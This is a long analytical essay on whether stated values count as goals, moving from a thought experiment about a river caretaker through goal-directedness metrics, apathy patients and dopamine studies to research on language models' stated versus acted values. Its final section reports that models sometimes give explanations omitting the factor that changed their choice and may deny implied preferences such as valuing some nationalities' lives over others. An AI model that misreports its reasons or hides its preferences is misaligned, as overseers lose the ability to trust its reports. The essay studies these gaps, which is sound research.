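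The bottom of the table shows a problem. Negative values of b describe someone who tends to do whatever is worse for the river, and they fit the unmoved caretaker best. As b becomes more negative, the predicted probability that she stays in approaches 1. She therefore scores 0.69 each morning, the same as she would score for the goal of a clean river if she opened the sluice every day.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that does as badly as possible by a goal scores as high as one that does as well as possible. They say this fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. They also suggest making the score negative if the system does worse than it would by acting at random. The unmoved caretaker would then score −0.69, but this is also wrong, because a negative score would imply that she is trying to keep the river dirty when she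 is only staying at home.

The observer can remove this difficulty by also varying the effects of the sluice, as in Kenton's test. Suppose opening the sluice helps the river on half the mornings and harms it on the other half, with the same chances as before, and everyone knows which kind of morning it is. The table compares the unmoved caretaker with three other women.

| | When opening helps | When opening harms | Average chance of a clean river | Score | Score with a sign |
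|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lover | Opens | Stays in | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Saboteur | Stays in | Opens | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Unmoved caretaker | Stays in | Stays in | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman who tosses a coin | Either | Either | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

A positive b now predicts half of the unmoved caretaker's mornings well and the other half badly, and a negative b does the reverse. No value of b predicts her behavior better than 0 does, so her score is 0. This seems right because, although she is much more predictable than the woman who tosses a coin, knowing what would be good for the river doesn't help anyone predict either of them. The saboteur does have a goal that concerns the river, and the sign of b shows whether that goal is to help or harm it.

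MacDermott and his co-authors recognise that their score depends on the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step leads them to different places. They suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this for future work.

Experiments with the measure used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 40 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. One experiment scored policies that mixed good moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the score for the grid's own reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.2 at 50% and almost to 0 at 90%. When a small neural network searched for whichever goal fitted each policy best, the scores were higher but fell in the same way, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09.

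In the other experiment, the policies were optimal, but the target grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The paper's explanation for the overall fall is that when many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed. When the neural network searched for the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the real one.

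These are small demonstrations with policies the experimenters built themselves. They show that the measure works much as its definition implies, but they don't test whether it matches people's judgements about which systems have goals.

### Goals that the tests miss

A person can have a goal that none of these tests detects. The table shows what would happen with four kinds of hidden goal, starting with the locked-in caretaker's.

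| Hidden goal | Comparing a goal with a rule | Changing what the sluice does | Scoring behaviour against a clean river |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no opportunity to act | Both descriptions predict that she stays in | She can't respond until someone unlocks the door | Her score is 0 |
| Another goal outweighs it | The observer misses it unless he considers both goals together | She responds if the sluice adds more than 0.61 | Her score is 0 if the sluice never adds more than 0.61 |
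| She plans to act on Friday | Before Friday, the observer misses it unless he knows that waiting is best | She responds if the high water is due on Tuesday instead | A record that ends on Thursday can't reveal it |
| Her ranking of a clean river above a dirty one never affects what she does | The observer misses it | She never responds | Her score is 0 once the sluice's effects vary |

MacDermott and his co-authors prove that any system, including the locked-in caretaker, scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a score of 0 shows a lack of evidence, which need not mean that the system lacks the goal.

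Another of their results helps an observer test whether an agent plans to act later. If the agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and the observer allows any utility function over each outcome, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. If the caretaker can affect next month's river only by keeping the gate in working order, an observer can check this week whether she oils the wheel. If she lets it rust, he has reason to doubt that she is waiting for high water. But if nothing she does before Friday makes any difference, he has to wait until Friday to check.

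Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that cases like the locked-in caretaker's reveal a flaw in the measure. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so random wandering looks the same as searching for cheese, and all behaviour gets the same score. In another example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, much as the contented caretaker's river stays clean whatever she does. These examples are less damaging to the measure if a score of 0 means only that the behaviour carries no information about this goal, rather than that there is no goal. Neither the contented nor the locked-in caretaker's behaviour carries such information.

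The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A caretaker who opens the sluice may want the whole river clean, or only the stretch she can see from her window. An experimenter could test which she wants by giving her a gate that cleans only that stretch, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. MacDermott's experiment with the larger target ran into the same difficulty, since the narrower goal fitted better than the one the policy was built for.

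Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that other agents make the calculation much harder. Suppose the caretaker's neighbour can open the sluice too, and the caretaker stays in because she expects him to go. An observer who treats the neighbour as part of the environment will conclude that she doesn't care about the river. To do better, the observer needs to know what she thinks the neighbour will do, which may depend on what the neighbour thinks she will do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

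Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen. They are right that the observer chooses which variables and candidate goals to consider, but he doesn't decide whether the caretaker's choices at the sluice depend on what the sluice does to the river. Two observers who test this with the same experiment should get the same answer, even if they disagree about whether to call it a measure of her goals.

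### Whether internal evidence can fill the gap

None of the three tests can detect a ranking that never affects behaviour. An observer who suspects that the unmoved caretaker has such a ranking would have to examine her internal states.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural and representational evidence. They note that an observer who can design the situations an agent faces can, in principle, work out its goal from its behaviour alone, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal perfectly in every new situation. Real systems often fail because they lack the ability, and behaviour alone may not show whether the ability or the goal is missing.

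Researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs for reading particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map. Evidence like this would help with the mistaken caretaker, because a move that looks foolish on the real map may be sensible on the system's internal map, just as raking the riverbed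 makes sense to someone who believes it cleans the water. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the real world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

But a system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. The caretaker knows what a clean river would look like and where the sluice is, so we would learn nothing new by finding this knowledge with a probe. A system can also respond to something irrelevant to its task. In one version of the maze, a key opened nothing, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. No one would have expected this from finding the goal square on the model's internal map.

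Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable mark inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that most pairs of goals are impossible to tell apart in this way, because so many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since they concede that the programs they used might be at fault, and a network that sorts points into two groups is not a clear example of something with a goal. But it is reasonable to worry that an internal state that marks a goal in one system may do something quite different in another.

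An observer can find out what a state does in a particular system by changing that state and seeing what happens. Arghal and co-authors mention a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. Changing that representation changed the moves the network predicted. This is much better evidence that the network uses the representation than showing that a probe can read the board from the network's activity, because a network could carry information that it never uses.

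Suppose a surgeon could reverse the state in which the unmoved caretaker ranks a clean river above a dirty one. If the caretaker still behaved exactly as before, at the sluice and everywhere else, then the ranking plays no part in selecting her actions. It might still be part of a desire on Strawson's or Schroeder's theory, but a clean river would not be her goal. If she stopped taking her old paint to the depot and poured it into the river, then the ranking had been guiding her actions, and the observer was wrong to watch only the sluice.

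The surgeon might instead leave the ranking alone and repair a damaged connection between it and the part of the patient's brain that starts movements. If the patient then got up and opened the sluice, the observer would have identified an obstacle to her acting without relying on her inaction.

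## Evidence from people and animals that do not act

Strokes, tumours and poisons sometimes seem to break the connection between what a person values and what they do. Neurologists have described people who are awake, can move and know what would be good for them, but stay where they are. Other patients want a great deal but can move little except their eyes. Comparing the two groups helps to show whether wanting and acting can be separated in real people as well as in thought experiments.

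### Patients who can move only their eyes

A person in the locked-in state is fully conscious but cannot speak or move, though they can usually still move their eyes. One cause is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in patients with this disease at their homes in Poland. Nearly all answered by blinking or by selecting letters on a screen with an eye tracker, and the interviews took three to four hours each.

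Seventeen of the patients breathed through a tube in the windpipe and were fed through another in the stomach. Doctors had connected many of them to the ventilator in an emergency, yet all 17 said they would choose both treatments again. On a 20-point scale measuring the wish for an earlier death, the median score was 4.5, and only two patients had a clinically significant wish to die sooner. Their carers, mostly partners or close relatives living in the same home, thought the patients were more depressed than the patients' own answers indicated.

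These patients clearly want things, and they act on their wishes as soon as somebody gives them a way to. Only one of them used eye-tracking in daily life, but it would be strange to think the others acquired their wishes when the researchers set up the screen. They are like the locked-in caretaker, not the Weather Watchers, so an action-based theory can easily allow that they have desires.

However, nobody could check their answers against what they would do if they had the choice, because Polish law offered no way to stop the ventilation. The researchers had also written to 103 carers to find these 19 patients, and contented patients may have been more willing to take part. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a separate survey of 65 locked-in patients, in which 72% said they were happy but 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them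 if their heart stopped, both of which would have been hard to tell by watching them.

### Patients who can move but do not start

Patients with akinetic mutism lie still and say almost nothing, so doctors can mistake them for locked-in patients. But Arnts, van Erp and colleagues explain in *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* that these patients can still move and speak. They rarely start to do either, don't begin to eat or drink, and seem indifferent to pain and thirst. When a telephone rings, they may suddenly speak for as long as the call lasts. According to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*, a patient may also swat a fly, which a locked-in patient could not do.

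A few patients have recovered and described what it was like. In 1983, the neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen reported on a woman who had stopped speaking after a stroke in the inner part of the frontal lobe. She later said that she had followed conversations but had nothing to say, her mind had been empty, and nothing had mattered. Arnts and colleagues cite a similar answer from a 1994 book by Damasio, in which a patient explained her silence by saying "nothing ever came to mind". A locked-in patient who recovered her speech would be unlikely to explain her silence that way.

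A related condition leaves people able to hold a conversation. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described it in 1981, in a patient whose brain damage followed a wasp sting. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three more patients, who had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving. They became active when somebody stimulated them and were otherwise inert. The damage was in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start movements. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that such patients typically feel that their mind is empty when nobody is stimulating them.

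*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his brain, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until he was asked something, and then answer briefly and sensibly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said nothing at all. He told his doctors "I have no go", and said that he did things only because he ought to, without liking them. In seven years he never complained or seemed bored.

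Other patients let themselves come to harm. A young woman's parents left her under an umbrella on a beach and found her hours later with heavy sunburn, because she had stayed where she was when the shade moved. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* tells what is probably the same story and adds that she felt the heat. The article is mainly about Mr M, who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would save him, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter coming to rescue him. He later told his family he just hadn't wanted to swim any more.

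Mr M at the bottom of the pool is the closest real counterpart to the unmoved caretaker. He had an easy action available, knew what it would achieve, and had no competing aim. But he didn't claim at the time that he valued being alive, and his own explanation was that he had lost a want.

### Whether these patients have blocked desires or none

Habib thinks these patients have trouble turning emotional experience into action, though under his model they may still have the experience. If they do, some of them could resemble Lauria's depressed Romeo, who badly wants Juliet to fare well but has lost the system that would move him to help her.

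But most of what the patients report doesn't fit Romeo. He would presumably be distressed that he couldn't help, whereas these patients rarely suffer from their inertia. One of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. A 70-year-old teacher in Scientific American's article said that her nephew's death was tragic and would once have devastated her, but was no longer such a big deal. She could still judge that something was bad, but the feeling that used to come with the judgement had almost gone.

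Memories of an empty mind are imperfect evidence. Someone who has a faint wish and never dwells on it may not remember it a month later. Mental activity can also continue in people who are inert. *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that Isabelle Arnulf and her colleagues woke patients of this kind from sleep and found that some had been dreaming, although their minds were blank by day. These dreams don't show that the patients wanted anything, since a person can dream about a meal without wanting one.

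One patient's recovery suggests that his desires had been missing or very weak while he was inactive. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker, for three years after a heroin overdose damaged his brain. At first he said that his mind was empty and that he had no feelings. He thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, but his doctors could not provoke any. Three years later he was choosing films and going shopping, and he reported more thoughts and stronger emotions. His scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had both improved by about 75%, while his memory and planning remained poor. His drive and his feelings improved together, whereas his drive could have returned without any change in his feelings if he had wanted things all along and had only been unable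 to start acting.

Mr M would eat when his family called him to dinner. The call might have released a desire for food, or he might equally have been doing as he was told. His family could test this by also asking him to do something he had never cared about, such as moving a flowerpot across the terrace. If he did that as readily as he came to dinner, his coming to dinner would be little evidence that he wanted to eat.

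Drugs raise the same difficulty. A man called Richard had lived with akinetic mutism for years when Arnts and van Erp gave him zolpidem, a sleeping pill. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the results were more spectacular than his doctors could have imagined. Richard may have had his desires all along, since a sleeping pill gives nobody a new reason to want anything, but the drug may instead have given him new ones, as with treatment for the depressed caretaker.

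The professor still got out of bed and did some teaching because he thought he ought to. If he was right that he liked none of it, his judgement about duty moved him without the usual feelings, as McDowell and Scanlon would expect. A defender of the action-based theory could answer that the professor still wanted to do his duty, and that people can want things they don't look forward to, as Jock does with his cold showers.

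When a patient does not act, observers often can't tell whether the patient has stopped valuing things or still values them but can't turn that into action. Researchers put patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often causes apathy, in a room stocked with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that these favourites did not encourage the patients to approach them. Either explanation fits this result. To tell which is right, researchers would have to put the food in the patients' mouths and look for signs of pleasure, as neuroscientists have done with rats.

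### Wanting and liking in rats

A rat licks its lips and paws when it tastes sugar, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. Human babies make some of the same faces. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used these reactions in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998) to find out what the chemical messenger dopamine does. Many scientists then believed that it produced pleasure.

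Berridge and Robinson injected a toxin that destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that process reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food available if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. But when the experimenters ran sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as often as healthy rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste after it was followed by illness, so their facial reactions were not just fixed reflexes.

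Berridge and Robinson concluded that reward has at least two parts. "Liking" is the reaction to the taste, and "wanting" is a pull towards the reward that makes an animal notice, approach and work for it. They put both words in quotation marks because neither has quite its ordinary meaning. A "liking" reaction such as a rat's lip-licking may not involve conscious pleasure, and "wanting" need not involve any thought about an outcome.

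Wanting can also increase without liking. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, bred mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran more directly to a sweet reward and paused less on the way, but did not show more signs of enjoying it than ordinary mice. People with addictions who crave a drug they no longer enjoy may be in a similar state.

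Theories of desire differ on whether the starving rats want the sugar. The action-based theory implies that they don't, because they do nothing to get it. A simple pleasure-based theory implies that they do, provided that licking their lips is a sign of pleasure. Schroeder's learning-based theory probably implies that they don't, because he identifies desire with a kind of learning driven by the dopamine they have lost. The experiment doesn't show which theory is right, but most people would find it odd to say that a rat wants food when it lets itself starve next to some. That intuition favours the action-based theory, or at least a theory in which action plays a large part.

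The rats are a more serious problem for the philosopher Carolyn Morillo's theory, which identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and pleasure with the release of dopamine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence that rats without this dopamine system still enjoy tastes suggests that dopamine is at most one cause of pleasure.

Liking without wanting would describe a caretaker who is delighted by clear water but feels no urge to work the sluice. But the rats lost the urge to seek food in general, whereas the unmoved caretaker fails to act only when it comes to the river, and these experiments give no evidence that such a narrow fault is common.

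### What an apathetic animal or person will pay

The starving rats had lost almost all their dopamine. John Salamone and colleagues studied animals with smaller losses and found that they still wanted food but would do less to get it. In an experiment reported in 1991, rats could press a lever for pellets they liked or eat ordinary chow that lay free on the floor. Healthy rats mostly pressed the lever. Rats with less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, pressed less but ate more chow, so they had not lost their appetite.

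*Anhedonia or Anergia?* (Salamone, Cousins and Bucher, 1994) describes another experiment, which used a T-shaped maze. One arm held four pellets behind a 44-centimetre barrier, and the other held two pellets with nothing in the way. Healthy rats usually climbed for the four. Rats with lowered dopamine usually chose the two, though they chose the four when there was no barrier. In a later version, the open arm was empty, and the rats with lowered dopamine climbed the barrier.

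The calculation that set an upper limit on the caretaker's concern for the river also works here. Suppose that every pellet is worth the same to a rat, and let c be the number of extra pellets that would just make the climb worthwhile. A rat that prefers two free pellets to four behind the barrier has a c of at least 2, because climbing would gain it only two more. If it climbs when the other arm is empty, its c is at most 4. The healthy rats climb for the four pellets even when two are free, so their c is at most 2. Lowered dopamine therefore made climbing more of a burden relative to the value of food, but the rats could still climb and still wanted to eat.

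When someone refuses to work for a reward, they may value the reward less or mind the effort more, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Campbell Le Heron and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct Effects of Apathy and Dopamine on Effort-Based Decision-Making in Parkinson's Disease*, offered patients different rewards for squeezing a handle with different amounts of force, so that they could separate the two. The apathetic patients turned down more of the small rewards than the other patients did. Dopamine medication, by contrast, made patients more willing to squeeze hard for a large reward. In these patients, apathy seemed to reflect indifference to small rewards more than aversion to effort.

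A drug that makes effort easier may therefore not help someone who cares little about the result, which may partly explain why such drugs work for some patients and not others. LD's doctors gave him levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and saw no change. *Dopamine Reverses Reward Insensitivity in Apathy Following Globus Pallidus Lesions* (Robert Adam and colleagues, 2013) describes another man with damage to the basal ganglia. Dopamine drugs made him respond to rewards again, and he became less apathetic in daily life.

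### People who mean to act and don't

Most people who fail to pursue what they say they value have nothing wrong with their brains. Psychologists have studied them mainly by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. In a 2002 review, Paschal Sheeran found that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in people's behaviour. In the studies with more detailed data, about 47% of the people who intended to act didn't, while only about 7% of those who had no such intention acted anyway. The gap between intention and behaviour therefore consists almost entirely of people who intended to act and didn't.

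These figures don't show that intentions cause behaviour, because someone who has exercised for years is likely both to intend to exercise and to do it. Thomas Webb and Sheeran addressed this problem in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), a meta-analysis of 47 experimental tests in which only some people received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments changed intentions by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by a d of 0.36, where d is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ.

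So when people's intentions changed, their behaviour then changed a little over half as much. The effect was smaller when people had less control over their behaviour and when circumstances encouraged habits. Later studies of exercise have found a gap much like the one Sheeran reported. Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes (2023) pooled them in *The Intention-Behaviour Gap in Physical Activity* and found that people did not act on nearly half of their intentions to exercise.

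The fact that half of all good intentions fail does not excuse the unmoved caretaker. Exercising regularly takes hours, while opening the sluice takes her one minute. If she meant to open it every morning and had an even chance of failing each time, she would fail ten times in a row in about one case in a thousand. The chances on different mornings are not independent, since whatever stopped her on Monday may stop her again on Tuesday, but then something in particular is stopping her, and an observer can look for it.

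### What people say they would pay

Economists have found a similar gap, which they call hypothetical bias, between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by James Murphy and colleagues (2005), reported a much smaller median ratio of stated to actual payment, 1.35. A few very large overstatements had pulled the average up. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) looked only at consumer goods and put the bias at about 21%.

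If the caretaker says she would pay £30 for a clean river, these ratios suggest she would really pay between £10 and £25, rather than nothing. This is a rough comparison because the averages may include people who would pay nothing, but on the whole people exaggerate how much they care more often than they claim to care when they don't.

People who overstate what they would pay for something may not be lying. In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias*, Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered people with diabetes a programme to help manage it, either for real money or as a hypothetical purchase. More people said yes when the offer was hypothetical. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only those who were definitely sure they would buy. Warning people not to exaggerate had little effect. Much of the overstatement seems to have come from people who didn't know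 what they would do.

### Three readings of the gap

When people say they have a goal but don't pursue it, they may be insincere, they may be wrong about themselves, or their desire may be real but too weak or too blocked to show in their actions. All three happen, and researchers can often tell which is the cause by changing one thing at a time.

People who feign a value usually do it for an audience. If the caretaker praises clean rivers at village meetings but rates them near the bottom of her list in an anonymous survey, she was probably saying what her neighbours wanted to hear. That explanation is much less likely if she also rates them highly in the survey.

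People can also be sincerely wrong about what they will do. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three percent said they would, but only 43% did. The students predicted their peers much more accurately, guessing that 56% would buy. An observer could ask the caretaker to bet on whether she will open the sluice this week. If she bets that she will, loses, and would make the same bet next week, she is wrong about herself. A caretaker who tells visitors that she has never touched the wheel would win by betting that she won't open it, so she could be wrong only about what her warm feeling for the river amounts to.

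A weak desire leads to action when acting becomes easy enough. The rats with lowered dopamine looked indifferent to the extra pellets until the free ones were gone. The water company could likewise shorten the job from a minute to a few seconds and see whether the caretaker does it. The unmoved caretaker has already refused the easiest thing she thinks would help, so she is unlikely to have even a weak desire.

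To show that a person's desire is blocked, we have to remove the obstacle without giving the person a new reason to act. Having the person make a plan comes close to this. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests in which people were asked to decide in advance when, where and how they would act, and found that these plans helped people reach their goals (d = 0.65). In a 1997 study by Orbell, Hodgkins and Sheeran, all the women who intended to examine their breasts and wrote down when and where they would do it followed through, compared with 53% of those who intended to but made no plan. But in a field experiment by Carrera and colleagues (2018), gym members who planned their visits went no more often than members who didn't.

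The table shows what each reading predicts for the caretaker, with weak and blocked desires separated.

| Why she stays in | She answers an anonymous survey | She bets on what she will do | The job takes three seconds | She plans to go at eight, straight after breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was insincere | Says the river hardly matters | Bets on staying in | Stays in | Stays in |
| She is wrong about herself | Says she values it | Often bets on going, and loses | Stays in | Stays in |
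| Her desire is weak | Says she values it | Could bet either way | Goes | Stays in, since the job is no easier |
| Her desire is blocked because she can't get started | Says she values it | Could bet either way | Stays in | Goes |

Real results would be harder to interpret, partly because more than one reading can be true at once. A woman with a weak desire may exaggerate it to her neighbours and come to believe the exaggeration. She might also follow the plan only because she promised someone she would go at eight. The observer can check for this by having her make an equally definite plan to do something she has never claimed to care about, such as moving a flowerpot, the same test Mr M's family could use. If she carries out both plans, she may just be someone who keeps to plans. If she goes to the sluice but doesn't move the flowerpot, there is good reason to think she wanted a clean river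 and needed help to start.

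## Language models that state values

It would be hard to try all these tests on one woman, because she would remember the earlier ones. Researchers don't have this problem with a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, and change one word or one consequence. Companies train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When asked what it values, a model can usually give a fluent answer, such as honesty, fairness or clean rivers.

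Language models now carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, but users set those tasks. When a model repairs a program on request, that is no evidence that the values it states, such as honesty or clean rivers, affect what it does. A stated value is one of the model's goals only if the model chooses some of its actions to bring about what it says it values.

### When the action is another answer

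In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They took 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They placed each one in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic, such as work in India. In each setting, the model rated how much it agreed with the value and, separately, chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

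The models' ratings of values conflicted with their choices of action in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations, depending on the model. In one case, a model rejected social power as a value for work in India, then chose an action in which the speaker makes the team's decisions and holds everyone to his deadlines.

Shen and her co-authors call the gaps alarming, partly because the average F1 scores were low, from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect. They note that random answers would score only about 0.3. But the models agreed with most of the values, and F1 here measures how well the two tasks match on the rarer disagreements. A model that agreed at random 75% of the time in both tasks would contradict itself by chance in 37.5% of cases (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and most of the models did so less than half as often. GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception. In 1,385 of its 1,421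 conflicts, it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it, so it may just have tended to pick actions that expressed the values.

A more basic problem is that the "action" is another written answer. One option describes choosing a health care provider for "my family", and a language model has no family. Shen and colleagues say they use "values" and "actions" only as labels for what they measure. Their second task is like asking the caretaker whether she is more like a woman who opens sluices or one who doesn't. Her reply might contradict her other statements, but giving it wouldn't open the sluice.

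*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared language models' answers to general questions with their choices in particular cases. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a driverless car should swerve into one person to spare five. But it answered that the car should not swerve when doing so would hit two people. Across 23 general questions, the probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the question became specific. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

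Not all of these shifts are failures to follow a stated value. Someone can accept killing one person to save five and still balk at killing two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which concerns people and not the model's own values. In the follow-up, GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking partner when the prompt called it Peter and the richer one when it was called Kate, though Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. When asked to explain its choice as Kate, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. A model's explanation of its choice can therefore leave out the feature that changed the choice.

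Both studies also forced the models to choose, so some answers may not reflect a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values by the answers. It then ranked the same values by each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and calculated how well the two rankings matched, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated rankings.

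For Llama 3.1 405B, the match was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because this removed the weakest comparisons. When the models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the match fell to zero or below for many of them, because they abstained so often that few choices were left to rank. Similarly, forcing the caretaker to tick a box on the water company's card would hide whether she has a preference.

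Mahajan and colleagues also showed each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely improved the match between the ranking and the model's choices, and often made it worse. If the ranking had already been guiding those choices, a reminder of it should have done little harm.

### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much bolder claim, that value systems have already emerged in language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and looked for the values that best fitted the model's choices:

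P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model is equally likely to choose either outcome. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, and valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible outcomes. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. Some of the rankings are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though according to the paper it may deny this preference if asked directly.

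A person could rank every river in the country consistently without ever acting on the ranking. To show that the models use their utilities, Mazeika and his co-authors asked them open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over from one kind of question to another, but not that the models would act on them, because they only had to give an answer.

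Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect how well a model works. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as a policy or saving the lives of people from a particular country. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

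This is close to telling the caretaker that a prize for her essay would pay for cleaning the river. If she wants a clean river, we would expect her to try harder than for a prize she cares less about. The researchers also changed the prompts in three other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| What they compared | How often the first version won | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement |
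|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome with a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An exhortation to do well with no exhortation | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" with calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| A harmful outcome with no sponsor at all | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with chance. The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the promise of an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. This is the best evidence so far that a consistent ranking can exist without working as a goal.

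Another possible explanation is that a model might work equally hard whoever benefits, as a good doctor does for patients she dislikes, since most of the outcomes involved saving lives. The models might also treat the sponsor as fictional. The last row of the table is some evidence against the second explanation, because a harmful outcome did make the work worse, but the models may have been responding to alarming words rather than the prospect of harm. Researchers could check by telling the models that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause unless the piece wins. A model that works to prevent harm should then write better, while one that reacts to the words should still write worse.

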